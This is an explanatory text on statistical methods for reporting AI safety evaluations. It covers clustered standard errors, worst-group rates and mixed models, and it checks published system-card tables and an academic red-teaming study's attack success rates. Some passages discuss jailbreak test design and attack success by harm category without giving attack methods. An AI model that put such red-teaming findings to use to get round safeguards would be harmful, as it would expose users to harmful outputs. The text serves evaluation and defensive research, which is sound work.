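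The label on an error bar matters because evaluators use the bars to show either one standard error or a 95% confidence interval. A bar of one standard error either way covers the true value about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide. If the one-standard-error bars of two equally precise scores barely miss each other, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in six. A blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that most published bars have no clear label and cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

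Overlapping 95% intervals don't prove that two models are equally good either. The direct test is an interval for the difference between them. If both models answered the same prompts, Miller recommends calculating that difference prompt by prompt, because both models tend to find the same prompts hard:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and one gets 83 right and the other 87. The standard error of the 4-point gap is 5.0 points if we ignore the pairing, and 3.6 if we account for it and the correlation between the models' per-question scores is 0.5. The gap could easily be chance in both cases, but a larger test might detect a gap of this size only with the paired calculation.

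### Intervals for related prompts

These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Safety prompts often come in families, such as translations of one request or several wordings of it. Statisticians call such families clusters, and Miller adapts a standard correction from the social sciences. If x is the result on an item, M the mean and n the number of items, then

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (xᵢ − M)(xⱼ − M)

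The sum includes every pair of different items in the same family, counted in both orders. If two related prompts both fail or both pass, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If results within a family are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the correction is close to zero.

Suppose the developer produced the 50 prompts in language C by wording each of ten requests five ways. The ordinary standard error of the 20% failure rate is 5.7 points. If the ten failures come from two requests that fail in all five wordings, the clustered standard error is 12.6 points. The 50 prompts then contain no more information than ten, and the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 51% instead of 11% to 33%.

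Miller's real data show that the effect can be large. The MGSM test has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error was 0.86 points by the ordinary formula and 1.62 by the clustered one, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The DROP test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. The clustered formula tripled its standard error, so its questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Miller suggests printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

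Anthropic recommends defining each family by the unit that the evaluator sampled, such as a passage of text. For a translated safety test, that unit is the original request. Jailbreak tests are harder to group because they often combine a few attack templates with many requests. Twenty templates and 50 requests make 1,000 prompts, but a claim about jailbreaks in general rests on only 20 examples. The clustered formula is also unreliable with few families, so the figure of 12.6 points for language C is a rough estimate.

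The talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* describes Miller's method as correct but narrow. It recommends generalized linear models, which cover most variations of the problem in one framework. An extended version of these models also helps with the next difficulty.

### False worst groups

Suppose a model fails on 4% of prompts in each of 20 languages, and a developer tests 50 prompts per language, so the expected number of failures is two in each. By chance alone, the worst language will show a failure rate of at least 10% in 63% of such tests, and at least one language will show no failures in 94% of them. A typical report would therefore show no failures in some languages and a failure rate of about 10% in another, even though the true rate is the same in all of them.

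A significance test for each language doesn't solve this. If the true rate is 4%, the probability of five or more failures in 50 is 4.9%, so five failures would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But that level is meant for a single comparison, and the developer picked the worst of 20 languages. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This lowers the limit to 0.25%, which a language needs eight failures in 50 to cross. False alarms become rare, but a real problem becomes easier to miss. Testing the worst language again on fresh prompts is better if the developer has the resources, for the same reason that fresh attempts corrected expected shortfall in the previous section.

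In the three-language test, language C had ten failures in 50. If its true failure rate were the pooled 2.1%, the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a million, so correcting for three languages doesn't change the conclusion. However, if the ten failures come from two of ten requests, the evidence against language C is much weaker. The chance of two or more of the ten requests failing is about 2%, and with three languages, at least one would show a result like that in about 5% of tests. The difference between A and B could be chance whether the developer counts individual failures or requests.

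Mixed models offer a way to steady all the group scores at once. In its February 2026 publication on statistical models, NIST recommends them as one promising approach to benchmark results. A version for the 20 languages would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + language effect + prompt effect

where p is the chance of failure. The model treats the language effects as draws from a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from the data. If the languages differ no more than chance would explain, the curve is narrow and the model pulls every language towards the overall level.

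The amount of pull is easiest to see in a simplified version that works directly with failure rates:

steadied rate = overall rate + k × (measured rate − overall rate)

k = spread² / (spread² + chance error²)

Suppose the true rates have a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 2 points. With 50 prompts, the chance error is 2.8 points and k is 0.34, so a measured rate of 10% becomes about 6%. With 500 prompts, k rises to 0.84 and the same measurement becomes 9%.

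NIST tried statistical mixed models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models gave similar scores to ordinary averages but measured the uncertainty more efficiently, provided that their assumptions fitted the data. They also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but on the table problems they were more consistent on each question and varied more from one question to another. A developer who saw that pattern in safety results would look for the specific prompts that fail.

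Steadying has a drawback in safety work because it most affects groups that are small and far from the average. With 50 prompts and the same k, a language whose true and measured rates are both 20% would come out at 9.5%. Such an outlier would widen the estimated curve, which would reduce this effect but not remove it. The developer should therefore print the measured rate as well. With only three languages, a mixed model has too little data to estimate the spread well, so it's better to use the raw rates and their intervals.

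### From Gender Shades to the current standards

Calls to report scores by group became prominent with *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program was right 87.9% of the time, but it misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs and about 61% of the errors.

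*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) uses the case to argue for breakdowns beside every total, but it attributes error rates of 34.7% and 0.8% to a single system with 90% accuracy. These are the highest error rates for the two groups across all three programs, and the 0.8% belongs to a different company's product from the one with the 34.7% rate. Anyone who quotes a worst-group score should check that both figures in the comparison come from the same system.

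Buolamwini and Gebru called for reports of accuracy by subgroup. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, turned this into a template in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They ask developers to name the factors that could affect performance and to give results for each factor alone and in combination. They also ask developers to explain their choice of metrics and how they estimated variation, and to provide confidence intervals where possible. The template leaves the choice of average to the developer.

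Later standards for reporting dangerous capabilities put more weight on precision. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For model performance, they ask for representative statistics such as the mean or maximum, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three predate the standard, so the comparison provides a baseline but can't show whether developers follow it.

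The US government's guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST released a draft called AI 800-2 on automated benchmark tests and asked for comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of its three parts covers analysis and reporting. The February publication, AI 800-3, asks evaluators to disclose their statistical assumptions and to say whether a score covers only the fixed set of questions or similar ones too. The choice affects the interval. The usual standard error is valid for the wider population but too large for the fixed set, because no uncertainty comes from the choice of questions if the claim is only about those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without a significant difference on similar questions. (The NIST centre responsible for both documents has recently become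 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' evaluation bodies, published *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to check whether a test has enough items and to validate automated grading against human judgements. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it excludes tests of safeguards, model tendencies and human uplift, which produce most of the headline scores in safety reports.

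The clearest official call for intervals comes from Canada's innovation department, ISED. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals, and gives the example of a score of 83 out of 100 with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. It also proposes that evaluators explain exactly how they calculate each measure, but doesn't mention weights or group scores. To report all eight items, a developer therefore has to combine guidance from several documents, most of which were written for other kinds of test.

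### What the developers print

Anthropic reports many of the items listed for its main safety score. For Claude Mythos Preview, it gives the breakdowns by reasoning mode and language described in the opening section. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, it adds margins of error of at most 0.15 points.

Those margins may be too small. If Anthropic gave a model the same prompts in seven languages and two reasoning modes, each prompt has at least 14 responses. If responses to the same prompt are as similar as in the multilingual mathematics test, and the margins treat them as independent, the true margins are about twice as large, or 0.3 points. Sonnet 5 would still differ clearly from Sonnet 4.6, since the gaps are about a point. The gap of 0.29 points between Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 would no longer be clear, even setting aside the difference in reasoning modes described earlier.

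Anthropic's reporting is less complete elsewhere. Readers have to infer the number of goals in the prompt injection tests from the percentages, and the uplift figure for Mythos Preview lacked most of the items on the list. On some recent capability benchmarks, Anthropic labels its error bars as the result of "bootstrap sampling within problems". According to the blog post on error bars, this could mean a standard error or a confidence interval. The wording also suggests that Anthropic resampled the attempts and kept the problems fixed, in which case the bars apply only to those problems.

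OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 uses a clear unit, violations per 100,000 turns of ordinary traffic. It also separates the kinds of harmful content and reports how far off the forecasting method was for an earlier model. Its weakness is that it tests for changes between models at the 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons. If ten independent categories had not changed, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them looked significantly different.

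Google DeepMind's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gives the main content safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the underlying rates. Readers can't judge such a change without knowing the starting rate. A drop of 10 percentage points could take a violation rate from 12% to 2%, which removes five sixths of the violations, or from 60% to 50%, which removes only a sixth. Adding the old and new rates would fix this with almost no extra work.

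### Too many numbers, noisy groups and misuse

Few people will probably read the full list, but the essential part fits in a short paragraph and the rest can go in an appendix. For the three-language test, a developer could write: "The model complied with 21 of 1,000 harmful prompts (2.1%, 95% interval 1.4% to 3.2%). The rate was 20% in language C (10 of 50, interval 11% to 33%) and at most 2% in the other two. Weighted by expected use, the overall rate is 4.1%."

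A file with the result for every item would be even more useful to specialists, who could then calculate any average they wanted. Burnell cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how readers could use such data. It presents a tool that lets people choose and weight kinds of prompt in LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and see how the ranking of models changes. Only ten participants tried the tool, so the study is more an illustration than evidence that readers want this much control. A longer report gives a developer more figures to choose from when writing the summary, which is another reason to choose the headline statistic in advance.

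The objection about noisy groups is more serious. Jung and colleagues divided 135,634 votes on 53 models into 400 topics. That leaves an average of about 13 votes for each model on each topic, far too few to rank the models on most topics. They found that finer divisions described the prompts better but steadily raised the chance that two models' results would overlap. They chose 400 topics as a compromise and grouped them into 53 broader categories, which they used to compare the models.

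A developer who designs a new test can avoid much of the noise by sampling more from small groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a study of how well language models imitate survey respondents, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) chose people so that every main group was well covered, and estimated the real distribution of human answers from the full survey. If the three-language test had about 333 prompts per language instead of 800, 150 and 50, the interval for language C would shrink from 11–33% to 16–25% at the same rates, while the interval for language A would only widen from 0.5–2.0% to 0.4–2.8%. This would change what the pooled rate measures, so the developer would have to state the weights. If nobody can collect more prompts, a wide interval is still more useful than no group score, because users of language C can see from it that the developer doesn't know how safe the model is for them.

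Detail can also help attackers. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous questions, jailbreak methods and part of any test set that developers could train on, and to share sensitive findings only with the developer or trusted institutions. All eight items can be reported without quoting a prompt. Whether to name the worst group is harder to decide, because an attacker who reads "20% in language C" learns which language to use.

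Withholding the name of the language would probably achieve little, because an attacker who tried ten harmful requests in each of the three languages could expect about two successes in C and most likely none in A or B. It would also leave a company serving customers in C without warning. But a specific jailbreak technique may take weeks of skilled work to find, so the developer can publish the success rate and the number of techniques tested, keep the method private until it has a fix, and give the details to a government institute that can check the figure.

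## How to check a published average

Few published tables contain every item on the reporting list in the previous section. A reader can still use the published figures alone to put limits on many of the missing items, and sometimes to calculate them exactly.

### Unit, average and weights

The first step is to write down what counts as one result, which average the publisher used and how much weight each group had, noting any of these the report leaves out. These details determine which of the limits below apply. The limit on the median holds only if the published average is a plain mean of the same values. The limit on a group's rate requires the group's weight, which is its share of all items if the average is pooled, or one divided by the number of groups if every group counts equally.

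### Limits on the median and on group rates

If none of the values is negative, the median is at most twice the mean. At least half of the values are at or above the median and the rest are at least zero, so the mean is at least half the median. A mean failure rate of 2% therefore allows a median of up to 4%. By the same argument, the 90th percentile is at most ten times the mean. For a score where higher is better, readers can apply the rule to the failure rate. A mean harmless rate of 98% is a mean failure rate of 2%, so the median harmless rate is at least 96%.

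There is no useful limit in the other direction, as the earlier example with a mean of 49% and a median of 0% shows.

A group's failure rate is highest if all the failures fall in that group:

highest possible group rate = average rate / group's share

An average of 2% allows a rate of 10% in a group that makes up 20% of the test, and 40% in a group that makes up 5%. A group that makes up 2% could fail every time. If the report gives the rates of some groups, the reader can subtract what they contribute:

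highest possible group rate = (average − sum of share × rate over the known groups) / group's share

In the three-language test, the pooled rate was 2.1% and language C made up 5% of the prompts, so its rate could have been as high as 42%. Language A's published rate of 1% accounts for 0.8 of the 2.1 points and lowers the limit to 26%. Language B's rate of 2% accounts for another 0.3 points. That leaves 1 point for language C, so its rate was 20%.

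These limits apply to the measured rates. In a small group, the true rate for similar prompts could be higher still.

### Reconstructing nine languages

Each further figure published with an average narrows the set of results that could have produced it. Suppose a developer tests a model in nine languages and reports a mean failure rate of 4% across the languages, a median of 2% and a range from 0% to 12%. In a footnote, the developer adds that it used 50 prompts per language and ran each one once.

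| What the reader knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| Mean of 4% | The median is at most 8% and the worst language at most 36% |
| Also the median of 2% | The worst language is between 6.5% and 28% |
| Also the range of 0% to 12% | The second-worst language is between 5.3% and 12% |
| Also the 50 prompts per language | The second-worst language had at least three failures, or 6% |

The third row follows from the sum of the nine rates, which must be 36 points. The lowest, middle and highest rates total 14 points, so the other six total 22. Three of those six are at or below the median, so they total at most 6 points. The remaining three must then total at least 16, so at least one of them is 5.3% or higher.

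Knowing the number of prompts helps because failures are whole numbers. The nine languages had 18 failures in total, and the published figures show that three of the languages had 0, 1 and 6. There are only 23 ways to divide the other 11 failures among the remaining six languages, if we ignore which language is which. In all 23, between two and four of the nine languages fail on at least 6% of prompts. The reader can't tell which languages these are, but can rule out a single bad language as the cause of the gap between the mean and the median.

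### Claimed improvements

When a report claims that a new model is safer than an old one, the reader should check whether the items, the groups, the number of attempts or the rule for excluding runs changed between the two results. The mix decomposition described earlier separates the effect of a changed mix if both reports give group rates. If they don't, a simpler calculation shows how much one group would have to change:

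change needed in the group = change in the average / group's share

A group that makes up 5% of the test would have to improve by 20 points to raise the average by 1 point on its own. A reader can judge whether a gain that large is plausible.

Readers can sometimes detect excluded runs by checking whether the published percentages are possible for the stated number of runs. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a test of its coding agent with 61 malicious prompts and 61 permitted ones, each run ten times, for a total of 610 runs of each kind. The table gives two percentages for each of four models, and none of the eight is a possible result of 610 pass-or-fail runs. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious requests, but 542 refusals would be 88.85% and 543 would be 89.02%. Its success rate on the permitted requests was 99.82%. If one run failed, there must have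 been between 541 and 571 runs, so at least 39 are missing.

The reason may well be harmless, such as crashed runs. But if 50 malicious runs are missing too, Opus 5's refusal rate over all 610 could be from 82% to 90%, depending on how those runs would have ended. The neighbouring test of malicious computer use passes the same check, because its 93.75% is exactly 105 of 112 tasks.

The last step is to recalculate the comparison with another reasonable average. This is necessary only if the new model does better in some groups and worse in others. The reader can try weighting the groups equally and weighting them by how often each comes up in their own use, and trust the ranking only if it stays the same under both.

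### Harmful requests to Claude Opus 5

The main safeguards table in the Opus 5 card averages over policy areas, languages and, for some models, reasoning modes. These are the results through the API without a system prompt:

| Model | Reasoning modes in the average | Harmless response rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | With and without | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 3.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | With and without | 96.65% (± 0.15) | 3.35% |
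| Claude Fable 5 | With only | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 3.06% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | With only | 97.09% (± 0.20) | 2.91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | With and without | 97.46% (± 0.13) | 2.54% |

The unit is one response to a harmful request, and the test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table doesn't give the number of prompts, the weights of the areas, the meaning of the margins, or separate rates for languages or modes. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gives separate rates for three areas. Opus 5 failed on none of the child safety requests, 0.72% of those about suicide and self-harm, and 3.11% of those about disordered eating.

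Another test in the card shows what the margins mean. Anthropic ran 120 conversations about elections on Claude.ai, where Opus 5 always reasons, and the model behaved appropriately in 91% of them. The 95% interval for that result is ± 5 points, which matches the margin Anthropic prints. Through the API, two modes would make 240 conversations and narrow the interval to ± 4 points, which also matches. The margins are therefore 95% intervals that treat every conversation as independent, although the 120 conversations come from only 12 scenarios.

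Knowing this, a reader can work backwards from a margin to the size of the test:

number of responses = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / margin²

where r is the failure rate. For Opus 5 this gives about 53,000 responses, or roughly 3,800 prompts in each combination of seven languages and two modes. For Fable 5, which has only one mode, it gives about half as many responses. So the margins in this table also treat the two responses to the same prompt as independent, and they are probably too narrow for the reason given in the previous section.

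The same formula gives about 3,700 responses on disordered eating, or 7% of the total. The share is almost the same for the other four models. For self-harm, the share is between 9% and 13%, with most estimates close to 10%. Equal weighting would give each area 6.25%. The table doesn't show whether Anthropic weights areas equally or by size, but under either weighting these two areas together contribute only about 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points to the failure rate of 3.66%.

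That leaves about 3.4 points for the other 13 areas. Anthropic says that Opus 5 scored slightly below recent models mainly because of its responses about illegal substances and disordered eating, but it gives no rate for illegal substances. The opening section put that area's weight at about 7%, based on the figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The same figures rule out a weight above 8.6%, because the failures in that area alone would then have exceeded the model's total. With a weight of 7%, Opus 5's failure rate on illegal substances depends on the other 12 areas as follows:

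| Average failure rate in the other 12 areas | Failure rate on illegal substances |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48% |
| 1% | 38% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 3% | 19% |

(The table assumes that child safety, where Opus 5 had no failures, also has a weight of 7%.)

The next step is to compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, whose score averages the same two modes. The gap of 1.12 points is more than five times its margin of error, and would still be more than twice that margin if the true margins were double the published ones, so Opus 5 did do worse on this test.

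Disordered eating explains very little of that gap. Opus 5's failure rate there was 0.81 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but the area has a weight of 7%, so it adds only 0.06 points to the total. If Anthropic is right that the two areas account for most of the difference, illegal substances must account for almost all of their share. Opus 5's failure rate on illegal substances must have been at least 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's for the two areas to explain half of the gap, and about 15 points higher to explain all of it.

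The two models tied on child safety and self-harm, so Opus 5 could lead in a reweighted average only if it did better in an area without a published rate. The 0.31-point gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is less certain, because it would fall within the margin of error if the true margins were twice as wide. The same is true of the 0.25-point gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on Claude.ai, where the two averages also cover different reasoning modes.

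Comparing cards from different months is riskier because the test may have changed. Anthropic published a harmless response rate of 99.64% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 96.34% for Opus 5 five months later. Changes to the test may explain part of this tenfold rise in the failure rate, from 0.36% to 3.66%. Opus 4.6 itself scored only 99.27% in April, after Anthropic added illegal substances to the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 98.53% in April to 97.71% in the June card for Sonnet 5.

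Each of the four models that appear in both the June and July tables has the same score in both, so there is no sign that the test changed again between those two. Sonnet 4.6 can therefore be used to link the April and July results. In April, Opus 4.6's failure rate was half that of Sonnet 4.6, a difference of 0.74 percentage points. Applying the ratio to Sonnet 4.6's June result gives Opus 4.6 a failure rate of 1.1% on the newer test, and applying the difference gives 1.6%. The increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is then about two- or threefold rather than tenfold. This estimate is rough because new prompts don't affect all models equally. Between the April and June cards, Mythos Preview's failure rate with reasoning rose by 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for Sonnet 4.6.

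The average over languages probably doesn't hide large differences. One language makes up a seventh of the test, so the limit allows a 26% failure rate in a single language. But for the six models that Anthropic's February and April cards break down by language, the best and worst languages are never more than 1.6 points apart. In both cards, the plain average of Opus 4.6's seven language rates also matches its headline score, as does the average of its two modes. Opus 5 could differ from all six earlier models, but there is no sign of this in the published figures.

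The choice of average also matters little for needless refusals. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests through the API. Even if all those refusals fell in one of 16 equally large areas, the model would have refused only 1.4% of the requests in that area.

The most useful extra figure would be Opus 5's failure rate on illegal substances, because different rates can produce the same headline score. If the rate were 25%, the other 12 areas would average about 2.3%, and failures would be fairly widespread. If it were 45%, they would average about 0.3%, and the developer would have one serious problem to fix.

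### A table from academic researchers

The same check works on results from outside the company. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, tested 26 models with attacks that interfere with a model's written reasoning or add misleading text to the prompt. Their safety score is the attack success rate over ten kinds of harm, and a separate table gives the rates of six models for four of these. Three of the six are:

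| Model | Overall | Economic crime | Violence | Copyright | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero | 72.25% | 78.38% | 59.46% | 94.29% | 52.94% |
| DPSK-LLaMA-70B | 72.29% | 56.76% | 56.76% | 94.29% | 79.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.05% | 29.73% | 32.43% | 31.43% | 29.41% |

The first two models have almost the same overall score, but attacks involving self-harm succeeded 26 points more often against DPSK-LLaMA-70B. If the overall score gives all ten kinds of harm equal weight, the six not in this table average about 73% for both models. Any one of those six rates could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

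A reader can work out the group sizes from the percentages. The self-harm rates all match whole numbers of successes out of 34, the copyright rates match 35, and the other two columns match 37, though multiples of these numbers would also fit. If the self-harm group has 34 prompts, its rates are 27 of 34 and 18 of 34, and a single prompt changes a rate by about 3 points.

A 26-point gap between groups of 34 is about 2.4 times its standard error. This would count as significant in a single comparison, but it is weaker evidence if the reader picked it as the widest of four gaps. The most helpful extra figure would be the number of self-harm prompts on which only DeepMath-Zero failed, which must be between 0 and 7. If it is 0, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time, and if it is 7, about 9%.

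Chen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models tend to be more fragile than the models they were built from. Their main table allows 12 such comparisons on safety. The reasoning model has the higher attack success rate in nine, the lower rate in two and the same rate in one. The mean difference is 4.9 points and the median is 3.3, so the choice of average changes the size of the result but not its direction. If each of the ten kinds of harm has about 35 prompts, only four of the 12 differences are more than twice their standard error, so the overall pattern is better evidence than most of the individual pairs.

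Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first under any weighting of these four kinds of harm, because its highest rate is 32% and the lowest rate of any other model in the six-model table is 53%. It also ranks first on the overall score.
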